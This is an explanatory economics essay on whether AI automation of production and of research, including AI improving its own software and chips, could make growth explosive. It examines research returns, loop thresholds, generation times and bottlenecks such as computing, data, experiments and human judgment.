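Suppose the elasticity of substitution between machines and resources is one half, resources at first receive 5 percent of income, and the efficiency of resource use never improves. The contribution of machines (their number times their productivity) could then grow ninefold, and output more than sixfold, before the resource share of income reached 32 percent. Output could never exceed 20 times its starting level. More efficient use of resources would raise both output figures.

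Trammell and Korinek cite studies finding that firms can barely replace energy with other inputs in the short run but can do so much more easily in the long run. They infer that the resource share has stayed low because people kept developing resource-saving technology. If so, today's low share doesn't prove that resources would stay cheap during a much faster boom.

Erdil and Besiroglu look instead at physical quantities, estimating that towns, roads and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. Sunlight leaves even more room for growth than land does, so they conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold even if each unit of output needed as much land and energy as today. At 30 percent a year, which they define as explosive growth, a hundredfold increase takes less than 18 years. Land and energy would therefore allow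 a short period of extremely fast growth if people were willing to build on most of the habitable land.

Building machines quickly enough might also be difficult. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached about 15 percent, so 30 percent would be twice as fast as the best precedent. They expect AI to help with construction and think such limits are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They note that growth has become about 30 times as fast since agriculture began and has met one major new limit, slow population growth. From this they calculate a 40 percent chance that another limit appears before growth speeds up tenfold again, although a single past limit is very little evidence. They consider the chance that a limit prevents explosive growth much smaller, because measured returns to scale are well above 0.68 and because the number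 of AI workers could grow fast enough to produce explosive growth for some time anyway.

Machines may also be unable to improve some of the tasks they take over. Aghion and colleagues give the example of generating electricity, where the laws of thermodynamics limit a power plant's efficiency. If such tasks are essential, they limit output just as scarce resources do. The supply of possible inventions might also be finite. Trammell and Korinek note that β would then eventually rise without limit and technology would stop improving.

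The table shows what the models predict in each case if the population is constant and the labor share is 60 percent before AI. When machines do only the production, technology grows by 1 percent a year.

| What machines do | No scarce resources | Land receives 5% of income | Nothing can replace resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| All production, no research | Growth rises without limit (Type I) | Growth rises toward 20% a year | Growth ends up at the pace of resource-saving technology |
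| All research, no production | Hyperbolic if the return is above 0.6, otherwise no lasting acceleration | Hyperbolic if the return is above 0.65 | Hyperbolic only if the return is above 1 |
| Both | Hyperbolic at any return above zero (Type II) | Hyperbolic if the return is above 0.05 | Growth accelerates at first, then slows if the return is below 1 |

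## What changes when AI improves the software and chips it runs on?

If AI can improve its own software and chips, growth could start to accelerate while people still do most of the work. Each improvement lets the same budget pay for more AI, and each advance in chips has so far made the next only slightly harder to find. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues find that growth can become hyperbolic once AI does 13 percent of workers' tasks in every part of the economy. The same calculation gives a threshold of 65 percent if technology is a single quantity, as in the models discussed so far.

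The low figure depends on strong assumptions about how well AI can make up for scarce human work.

### Two technologies that help each other

Let S stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing. Let H stand for the quality of hardware, measured by how much computing a dollar buys. Software researchers run experiments on chips, and chip designers work with software, so progress in each field depends on both:

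growth rate of S ∝ S^(−βS) × H^(φS)

growth rate of H ∝ H^(−βH) × S^(φH)

As before, βS and βH measure how strongly ideas get harder to find in each field. The spillover φS is the percentage by which software research speeds up when hardware improves by 1 percent, and φH is the percentage by which hardware research speeds up when software improves by 1 percent. (In the search models, φ had a different meaning.)

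Without spillovers, a constant research effort would yield slower and slower progress in both fields. With them, software progress speeds up if

φS × growth rate of H > βS × growth rate of S

and hardware progress speeds up if

φH × growth rate of S > βH × growth rate of H

Multiplying the two conditions makes the growth rates cancel. Both fields can therefore keep accelerating only if

βS × βH < φS × φH

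Suppose βS is 1, βH is 0.2 and both spillovers are 0.5. The left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.25, so acceleration is possible. If software improves by 4 percent a year and hardware by 9 percent, software's growth rate rises by 0.5 × 9 − 1 × 4 = 0.5 percent of itself each year, and hardware's by 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 9 = 0.2 percent. If both spillovers were 0.4, the right side would be only 0.16, and progress in both fields would eventually fade.

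The spillovers are largest when AI does the research. If spending on chips stays constant, the number of AI researchers is proportional to S × H, because better software and better hardware both let the same money run more of them. Better software then speeds up software research as well as hardware research, which offsets part of the growing difficulty in its own field. The condition becomes

(βS − λS) × (βH − λH) < λS × λH

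Dividing by βS × βH and rearranging gives

rS + rH > 1

Here rS and rH are the returns to research, λ/β, in software and hardware. If both were 0.6, the two fields together would sustain acceleration, although neither could alone.

### When AI also pays for more chips

AI also produces goods and services that people pay for, and its owners can spend the income on more computing. If a fixed fraction of output Y goes to chips, then

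number of AI workers ∝ S × H × Y

Cunningham and colleagues note that Y can also stand for a single AI company's revenue. This smaller loop could speed up AI progress even if GDP barely changed, and they consider it self-evident that the loop is already operating.

In the full model, AI does a fraction of workers' tasks in each of four sectors. The fraction is fY in producing goods and services, fS in software research, fH in hardware research and fA in all other research. To see how the loop works, suppose the number of AI workers rises by 1 percent.

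Effort in software research then rises by fS percent, which eventually makes software fS × rS percent better. Hardware improves by fH × rH percent in the same way. In production, labor input rises by fY percent, and so does output once savers have added machines to match. Other research raises general technology by fA × rA percent, which raises output by fA × rA / (1 − α) percent once savers have added machines.

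Each percentage point of better software, better hardware or higher output adds one percent to the number of AI workers. Growth is therefore hyperbolic if the four effects add up to more than the original 1 percent:

fY + fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA/(1 − α) > 1

The left side is the loop gain. Without the software and hardware terms, the condition is the earlier threshold for machines that do both production and research. It means that every dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put it in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

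To put numbers on the condition, they use a labor share of 60 percent and returns to research of 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for the rest of the economy:

fY + 1 × fS + 5 × fH + 0.53 × fA > 1

### How little automation is enough?

The coefficients add up to 7.53, so AI reaches the threshold when it does 1/7.53, or 13 percent, of workers' tasks in every sector. If AI worked only in software and hardware research, it would have to do 17 percent of the tasks in those two fields. In hardware research alone, 20 percent would be enough. In software research alone, AI would have to do all the tasks just to reach the threshold. Fully automating only other research would raise the gain to 0.53, which is below the threshold of 1.

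Hardware matters so much because its measured return is high. One percent of the tasks in hardware research has as much effect as 5 percent of the tasks in goods production, and about as much as 9 percent of the tasks in other research. In their column, Davidson and colleagues say that a hardware task has about ten times the effect of a task in final goods, but the coefficients in the working paper imply five times the effect.

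Further automation has a larger effect as an economy approaches the threshold. If AI does 10 percent of the tasks in every sector, the gain is 0.75, and a 1 percent increase in the AI workforce eventually grows to about 4 percent. At a gain of 0.9, it would grow to 10 percent. According to Davidson and colleagues, AI has to do 8 percent of tasks to double the economy's long-run growth rate, and only 5 percentage points more to make growth hyperbolic.

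These thresholds depend on how effort and progress are counted. With other methods, the return could be about 0.6 for software or 2.5 for hardware. The table applies the formula to such lower returns. Its last column gives the share of tasks AI must do in every other sector, assuming it does all software research.

| Returns to research | Share of all tasks | Share of software and hardware research | Share of hardware research alone | All software research, plus this share elsewhere |
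|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software 1, hardware 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% | any |
| Software 1, hardware 2.5 | 20% | 29% | 40% | any |
| Software 1, hardware 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% | any |
| Software 0.6, hardware 5 | 14% | 18% | 20% | 6% |

Even a hardware return of 1 raises the general threshold only to 28 percent. The software return hardly affects that threshold, but it matters a great deal if AI companies automate their own software research ahead of other sectors.

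Under this condition, a task counts as automated only if AI does it in place of people and running more AI keeps adding to the result. A coding assistant that makes an engineer faster doesn't qualify if the engineer still has to check every line.

The low thresholds also depend on tasks combining in Cobb-Douglas form. Suppose instead that the elasticity between tasks is one half, and that AI does 20 percent of hardware research and nothing else. At first, 1 percent more AI workers add 0.2 percent to research effort, and the gain is 1. If the AI workforce then grows tenfold while the human workforce stays the same, 1 percent more AI workers add only 0.024 percent, and the gain falls to 0.12. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and show in an extension that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

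### How soon could growth explode?

The loop gain doesn't show how long output takes to become infinite, so Davidson and colleagues estimate this by simulating the model with starting values that match recent trends in AI progress. The table shows their estimates for three scenarios, with the loop gain calculated from the formula.

| What AI does | Loop gain | Years until output becomes infinite |
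|---|---|---|
| All software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |
| 20% of tasks in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 |
| 15% of tasks in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 |

The scenario with full software automation reaches the singularity three years earlier than the one with 20 percent automation everywhere, even though its gain is lower. A likely reason is that the AI workforce is already growing very fast at the start. Software research effort grows as fast as that workforce when AI does all the research, but only about a fifth as fast when AI does a fifth of it.

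The six-year scenario needs a software return of at least 0.67. With a return of 0.6, the gain would be 0.93, and growth would speed up for a time but not explode. Estimates of the software return include values both above and below 0.67.

The starting values are also questionable, because they imply investment rates of 41 and 25 percent, which Davidson and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. Both exceed the 23 percent that Fernández-Villaverde uses as a benchmark for saving in the United States. When Davidson and colleagues start the simulation from a lower path, growth takes longer to explode. The lower path may be more realistic, because spending on chips can't grow faster than the economy forever.

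A more detailed simulation gives some support to the idea that such investment could pay off. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model meant to combine the views of economists and AI developers. They find that AI sets off surges in growth more easily than expected, and that the results justify much larger investments in AI. Even if the returns would justify that investment, people might not save enough to fund it.

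Two other simplifications affect the dates. In the simulation, AI takes over its share of tasks all at once, and that share never grows. In reality, companies would adopt AI over several years, which would delay the start, but the loop would then strengthen as AI took over more tasks. The simulation also has no training stage, so better algorithms immediately make every AI worker more productive. In practice, an AI company has to spend time and computing power training a new model before it can use a better algorithm.

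Davidson and colleagues say that near the threshold, output could take many decades to diverge. They present their result as showing what is possible, and they regard the six-year figure as a rough, illustrative calculation.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of the research organization Forethought asked a narrower question. They examined whether AI progress itself would accelerate once AI did all the work of improving AI, whatever happened to GDP. They distinguish three loops, in which AI can write better software, design better chips, or build more chips with the help of robots. The table gives their estimates of the return in each loop and of the chance that progress would accelerate, leaving aside regulation and other human decisions to slow it down.

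| Loop | Return | Chance from this loop alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | about 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The estimate for chip technology shows why they call the piece a rough research note. They start with a return of about 5 on all hardware research spending. They assume human thinking accounts for 60 percent of that effort, which lowers the return to 3. They then double it to 6, because more computing lets companies run more AI and also train more capable models, and finally lower it to 4 because easy improvements run out. A return of 4 would be far above the threshold, but they put the chance of acceleration at only 65 percent, partly because experts warn that today's chip technology is approaching its physical limits.

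The argument for chip production is the same as the earlier one about machines that build more machines. Copying alone gives a return of one, and any improvement in the robots raises the return above one, unless raw materials become so scarce that extracting them takes more and more work. In the past, innovation has more than made up for such scarcity.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill combine the loops by adding up the returns of each. This extends the rule rS + rH > 1 to chip production. It matches the working paper's formula when AI does all the work in the sectors concerned. The formula also covers cases in which AI does only part of the work, and it includes a link from the rest of the economy back to AI.

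Adding a second loop raises the estimated chance of acceleration only from 65 to 75 percent. If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one of them could sustain acceleration alone would already be 83 percent. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill explain that the loops share weaknesses. For instance, if extra computing doesn't make AI more intelligent, better chips and more chips both help less. If extra intelligence doesn't help with research, all three loops are weaker.

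These probabilities concern acceleration, which can be slow. A central estimate they cite for the software return is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose AI takes over all software research while computing power stays fixed, and software efficiency at first triples each year, roughly its pace since 2012. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the equations give infinite efficiency after about nine years. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, the return is still 1.2, but the time doubles to about eighteen years.

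The loop through chip technology could also be slower than the progress of individual design tools suggests. Synopsys, which sells chip design software, has reported that AI agents produce validated code describing how data moves through a chip up to 50 times faster. Wang (2026) points out in *Between Spark and Silicon* that such figures do not mean an equal cut in the time needed to deliver a chip. Engineers still have to check that a change works with the rest of the design, lay out the circuit, and have the chip manufactured and tested. If producing the validated code used to take a fifth of a two-year project, a 50-fold speed-up shortens the project to a little over 19 months.

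Those later stages often go wrong. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which the first manufactured chips worked in only 14 percent of projects, and 75 percent of projects fell behind schedule. AI agents can also produce more candidate designs than a company's engineers and computers can check, which could even reduce the number of accepted designs. In the growth model, a large gain in writing chip designs may therefore mean only a small fH, the share of hardware research that AI does.

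### How long one trip around the loop takes

In the growth equations, an improvement speeds up research as soon as somebody finds it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that the delay between finding an improvement and using it in research matters. AI improves in steps, because each new model or chip has to be ready before it can help develop the next. Ord calls the length of each step the "generation time".

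The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an extreme case in 1985. Suppose AI does all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but only because the time each doubling takes shrinks toward zero.

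The result is different when each generation takes a fixed time. In the table, AI capability starts at 1 and at first grows 50 percent a year, and its growth rate is proportional to the capability already reached. Improvements feed back continuously in the second column, but take effect only at the end of each generation in the other two.

| Year | No delay | Six-month generations | One-year generations |
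|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | infinite | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 3 | – | 19 | 6.1 |
| 4 | – | 3,200 | 24 |

With a fixed generation time, capability never becomes infinite at a finite date, however much each generation adds, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total, and capability to keep rising past every limit. Solomonoff's generation times shrink quickly enough. A sequence of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, would not produce a singularity because its total grows without limit.

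Ord therefore expects a strong loop to normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. The threshold for acceleration stays the same in this kind of model, so the conditions on the returns to research still determine whether the growth rate rises. But a date such as six years has a different meaning, because growth would still be finite at that date if each generation takes months.

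The difference may be modest for an economy, since capability still quadruples in the fourth year in the column with one-year generations. Even a constant speed-up can be large. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

The length of a generation depends on what the AI is improving. Designing the software that connects an AI model to its tools can take seconds, while developing a better way of training models takes months. Developing a successor to today's most advanced method for printing circuits on chips could take decades. Ord doubts that the fastest loops can go far alone, because an AI system that keeps redesigning its tools still uses the same model. Longer loops improve more of the system, but each probably has some minimum duration.

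If so, growth could go through several phases. At first, AI would improve exponentially, at a rate limited by how fast people can do the research. As AI took over the research, each generation would take less time to develop and the growth rate would rise. Once generation times reached their minimum, progress could continue at a fast but constant growth rate, provided that each generation still improved AI by the same percentage. Eventually, progress would level off near some limit of the chips, the algorithms or the training data.

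Given this possibility, a return above one over the past decade is evidence for acceleration, but it doesn't prove that the return will stay above one or that generation times will keep falling. Ord points out that Davidson and colleagues measure AI by its computational efficiency, so their model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor, not in its intelligence. The model could therefore understate progress, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But even unlimited computing power might not make AI good at work whose quality nobody can score reliably, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers.

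Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training, first on large amounts of data and then on tasks with checkable answers.

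## Which parts of research could hold the rest back?

The low thresholds for software and chips assume that research tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, so that more AI can always partly make up for scarce human work. If the tasks are gross complements instead, the slowest ones limit overall progress. Researchers could have almost unlimited help with code and calculations and still have to wait for an experiment to finish or for someone to make a decision.

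### When every step is necessary

Suppose a research project takes a year of programming followed by a year of experiments. If AI does the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 1.1 years instead of 2. Even if AI does the programming instantly, the project still takes a year, so the pace of research only doubles. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

The laboratory could do better by spending its programming budget on experiments. If twice the money makes the experiments twice as fast, the project takes six months and the pace quadruples. But money can't speed up some experiments, such as a trial that follows patients for five years.

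More generally, let σ (sigma) be the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks, and the laboratory moves their budget to the others, then

maximum speed-up = (1 / share of budget that the other tasks had before)^(1/(1−σ))

If the other tasks had half the budget, the maximum would be 2 at an elasticity of zero, 4 at one half and 16 at three quarters. The limit disappears only when the elasticity reaches one.

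In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly, including many services, tend to expand. Aghion and colleagues apply this "cost disease" to research. In the example with an elasticity of one half, programming at first takes half of the budget, and doubling AI's programming productivity speeds up research by 37 percent. Once AI is a hundred times as productive at programming, the laboratory spends only 9 percent of its budget on it, and another doubling speeds up research by about 5 percent. Growth then depends on the tasks that Aghion and colleagues call "essential and yet hard to improve".

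The task model of production puts a ceiling on output, and the same ceiling applies to research. With an elasticity of one half, research effort can't exceed L / (1 − f)², where L is now the number of human researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks, the ceiling is 100 times what the researchers could do alone. With a return to research of 0.32, reaching that ceiling would eventually raise technology more than fourfold. After that, growth would again depend on the number of human researchers.

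### How much of the work would AI have to do?

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), a later paper by Aghion's coauthor Benjamin Jones, models how large the speed-up could be. In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible. The speed-up depends on the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back research as a whole.

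People's pay accounts for about two thirds of research spending in rich countries, and equipment, buildings and materials account for the rest. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, research would speed up only 2.25-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution of one half. If AI could take over only half of the non-human work, because laboratories still needed microscopes and buildings, the speed-up would be 1.44-fold.

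AI could speed up research much more by taking over work that people do now. The table applies Jones's formula to a field in which people at first do half the tasks.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Machines as productive as today | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
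| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | no limit |

AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the research tasks people now do to speed up research tenfold, however intelligent it was. Jones applies this result to a scenario from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in which a data center holds a "country of geniuses". Even millions of such geniuses could not speed up research tenfold if people still had to do most of their current research tasks. But if AI did 80 percent of those tasks, machines about ten times as productive as today's would be enough.

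These figures are for the initial speed-up, before ideas get harder to find, and they depend heavily on the elasticity. Jones takes the value of one half from a 2019 study of scientific teams and inventors, which found that researchers' contributions were gross complements in all of the hundreds of fields it covered. But the study compared teams with different members, and machines may combine with people differently than people combine with each other.

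Past tools provide some further evidence. Jones estimates that inverting a single large matrix for a statistical analysis would take a lifetime by hand, while a computer needs a minute. Economics has not sped up nearly that much, so other tasks must have held it back. But a tool that does one narrow task belongs in the top row of the table, where progress is slow no matter how good the machine is. We therefore can't infer from its history what would happen if AI took over most of the work.

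Jones also describes a "double bottleneck". Even if research speeds up greatly in some fields, the economy still needs products from the others. Suppose people spend half their money on goods whose technology improves by 20 percent a year and half on goods where it improves by 2 percent. Overall productivity grows by 11 percent a year at first. If the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is one half, spending shifts to the slowly improving goods, and growth falls to about 4.6 percent after 20 years.

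### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much such weak links have mattered in the US economy. No official record exists of which tasks machines have taken over, so in a step they call heroic, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each one machines did in different years.

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. At that value, improving machines without giving them new tasks lowers capital's share of income, just as better programming tools lowered programming's share of the research budget. Capital's share has not fallen, so machines must have been taking over new tasks. From this, they infer that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new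 tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth.

The exact figures are fragile. If automation advanced only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. Two months earlier, in a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti had put the gap at 5 points or more across all the industries they studied. With an elasticity of 0.1, freezing automation still removes most of the growth, 57 percent.

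Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. If machines across the economy keep improving as fast as they have in private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060 incomes are 13 percent higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

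In the slower scenario, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or people must always do 3 percent of them. After that, if people must still do those tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent, the rate at which people improve at their work. The faster scenario is harder to connect to the present because its growth starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will arrive sooner than Jones and Tonetti expect.

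### Computing for experiments

Cunningham and colleagues list human labor, data and several uses of computing among the inputs that could run short in AI research. Researchers in the field worry most about computing. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees brought up computing as a limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some regarded the shortage of computing as an engineering problem, while others saw physical limits.

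AI researchers need computing power because they learn much of what they know by training models and seeing what happens. Better thinking can replace some of these experiments. A researcher who chooses and designs experiments well needs fewer of them, and can try an idea on a small model first. But an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers' work can replace computing. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies should have responded by using far more computing per employee if computing and researchers are gross substitutes, but the response should have been weaker if they are gross complements.

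The simplest version of the analysis gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that when the price of computing halves relative to pay, companies use about six times as much of it per employee. This suggests that many AI researchers could make good progress without more computing.

Whitfill and Wu's other version gives the opposite result. Here they assume that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, so they count how many experiments near that size a company can afford. These experiments have become more expensive because models have grown faster than computing costs have fallen. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, doubling the number of researchers achieves nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

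Software progress can accelerate on a fixed supply of chips if the elasticity and the return to research are both above one. If the elasticity is below one, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances (a negative β). Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced the same acceleration.

The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used to train its models. That ratio comes from a 2024 news report about OpenAI. It also determines their figure for how many large experiments each company could run, which is the most important measurement for the second version. The first version's result depends on how they calculate the price of computing.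 When they use another method, the estimated elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below one.

A shortage of computing power for experiments would slow AI research rather than stop it, because companies keep adding chips. Researchers could also learn to draw conclusions from smaller experiments. If a model a thousandth of the usual size gave equally reliable results, the same chips could run a thousand times as many tests. But this gain happens only once, so to keep progress accelerating on a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have to keep shrinking their experiments relative to the models they were developing.

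### Data and practical experience

Companies have been enlarging their AI models faster than people write new text worth training them on. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses this "data wall" and some ways around it. AI systems can generate text themselves, though it is unclear how much this helps train better models. They can also practice in simulations, or learn by acting and observing the results.

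Simulation and practice can make up for a shortage of data, but they need more computing and therefore more chips. They work best where a computer can check the answer, such as whether a program runs or crashes. A simulation of an illness that nobody understands can only reflect what its makers already believe, so somebody has to collect new data from patients.

Other knowledge comes from making and using things, which economists call learning by doing. Suppose the cost of a battery falls by 20 percent each time the total number ever made doubles. If production grows by 3 percent a year, that total doubles about every 23 years and the cost falls by 1 percent a year. At 30 percent growth, the total doubles in less than three years and the cost falls by 8 percent a year.

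Learning by doing would therefore be a tighter limit if AI automated only research. If robots also make the goods, experience grows with output, and learning by doing can speed up with the rest of research.

### Experiments on the physical world

Long clinical trials hold back drug development, however quickly AI finds candidate drugs. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, greatly speeds up protein structure prediction, but Benjamin Jones thinks this has not made drug development as a whole much faster.

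Fields differ greatly in how much of their work a computer can do. Suppose physical experiments take 80 percent of the research budget in one field and 5 percent in another, and AI becomes infinitely productive at everything else. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, research becomes 1.6 times as fast in the first field and 400 times as fast in the second. Jones expects large gains in pure mathematics and software design, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

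A slow experiment delays results, but it doesn't necessarily limit how many arrive each year. If AI found ten times as many promising drugs, companies could test them all at the same time, and after the usual delay ten times as many drugs could reach patients every year. Testing would cost about ten times as much, and companies would need far more volunteers and doctors. AI could save some of that money by choosing better drugs to test.

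The delay still slows the research loop, because nobody can build on the result of a ten-year trial until it is over.

### Human judgment

Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Many of the researchers interviewed about automating AI research likewise thought AI lacked creativity or "research taste", the ability to sense which ideas are worth pursuing.

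Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in large numbers. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 ideas, ten of them good, and an expert can assess ten a week. The expert would need almost two years to assess them all, and proposing 10,000 ideas of the same quality would only make the list longer. If AI can narrow the 1,000 ideas to 100 without losing the good ones, the expert needs ten weeks.

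Checking matters especially where one mistake can ruin the whole result, as in rocket design. Benjamin Jones notes that AI could do a larger share of research if it could reliably check its own work. Judgment may therefore hold research back for less time than clinical trials or the supply of chips, since machines need no scarce material to learn it. But they need feedback, and in some fields it takes years to find out whether an idea was good.

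### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

A ceiling on research matters less if it keeps rising, which is how growth can still become explosive in the extended model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also argues that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an acceleration if automation advances quickly.

How fast is fast enough? As the human share of tasks shrinks, people can concentrate on fewer tasks, and the ceiling on research effort rises:

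growth rate of the ceiling = rate at which the human share shrinks / (1 − σ)

For progress to accelerate, the ceiling must rise faster than the research effort that steady progress requires:

rate at which the human share shrinks > (1 − σ) × growth rate of effort needed for steady progress

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives this condition for AI research and compares it with data. It uses the number of staff at leading AI companies as a proxy for research effort, and that number has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The table shows how quickly the human share would have to fall at different elasticities.

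| Elasticity between research tasks | Required yearly fall in the human share of AI research |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.61 (Tadepalli's central value) | 28% |

This is a demanding pace. At 35 percent a year, the share of tasks done by people would fall to about an eighth of its starting level in five years.

Tadepalli nevertheless estimates that AI is advancing fast enough. The evaluation organization METR measures the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. This length, called the time horizon, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Some of the progress came from larger training runs, so Tadepalli counts only the 46 percent attributed to better software. Even then,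 the human share of the work shrinks by about 69 percent a year, more than any row of the table requires. At the central elasticity, the condition would still hold if each doubling automated only 23 percent of the remaining work.

The weak point is the assumption that performance on test tasks carries over to research. METR's tasks have clear goals, and a model that succeeds half the time may still need a person to check everything it does. The longest tasks also aren't necessarily the hardest to automate, since choosing a research direction can be hard but take only an afternoon. Measuring how much research AI has automated would be better, but AI companies have published little of the necessary data. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic researchers sorted the company's model development work into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but released only overall shares.

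Fast automation is also not enough by itself. If the supply of chips is fixed, giving AI more tasks spreads the same computing more thinly, so each chip must also do more research work. Tadepalli's central estimate is that doubling cumulative research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient to run, barely more than the twofold gain required. When Tadepalli varies all the inputs within plausible ranges, automation is fast enough in 85 percent of the simulations, but both conditions hold in only 49 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which could hold back AI research even if both conditions hold.

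For the economy as a whole, the required speed of automation is much lower, because research effort grows much more slowly there. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, it initially grows about 3 percent a year, along with output. Subtracting the 0.5 percent a year by which people improve leaves 2.5 percent. With their elasticity of 0.3, this means machines have to take over about 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The scenario based on private business starts just below that threshold, at 1.7 percent, and the one based on computers starts at 4 percent. But passing the threshold doesn't make growth fast right away, and even in the computer scenario the explosion takes about 40 years.

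Both calculations also assume that AI can eventually take over every research task. If people always had to do 3 percent of the tasks, the acceleration would eventually end. But research effort could first rise to about 1,100 times what the human researchers could do alone if the elasticity were one half, or about 150 times if it were 0.3. A few tasks that AI can't do could therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow a very large boom, as long as there were enough chips and laboratories to support it.

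## Could competition or limits on parallel work cancel the gain?

Machine researchers can raise growth only if a shortage of research effort is holding it back. Semi-endogenous models assume that it is, and that growth hasn't risen along with the number of researchers because ideas get harder to find. In fully endogenous models, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever, but something else stops a larger number from raising that rate, perhaps the time that experiments take or the weak reward for inventing something that a rival will soon replace. In either case, adding AI researchers wouldn't raise growth.

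### A ceiling on the pace of research

Suppose engineers need a year to build and test a new engine, and use the results to design the next one. A hundred teams can test a hundred designs at once and pick the best, but they all have to wait a year before they can build on it. If most research works like this, it has a maximum pace. Trammell and Korinek write this as

growth rate of A = f(R)

The function f rises with research effort R but never passes a ceiling, and ideas don't get harder to find (β is zero). A simple example is

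growth rate of A = ceiling × R / (R + R0)

where R0 is the effort that yields half the maximum growth rate.

US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If growth had been at half of its ceiling in the 1930s, that rise would have almost doubled it, to 96 percent of the ceiling. Growth did not rise, so on this theory it must have been close to the ceiling all along. If it was at 90 percent in the 1930s, it is now at 99.5 percent, and even an unlimited number of machine researchers could raise technology growth only from 1 percent a year to 1.005 percent.

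*Growth without Scale Effects* (Young, 1998) presents an early model of this kind. It has no strict ceiling, but progress on each product rises only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers, as Trammell (2025) explains in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. Increasing the number of researchers from a million to a billion therefore speeds up progress by 15 percent.

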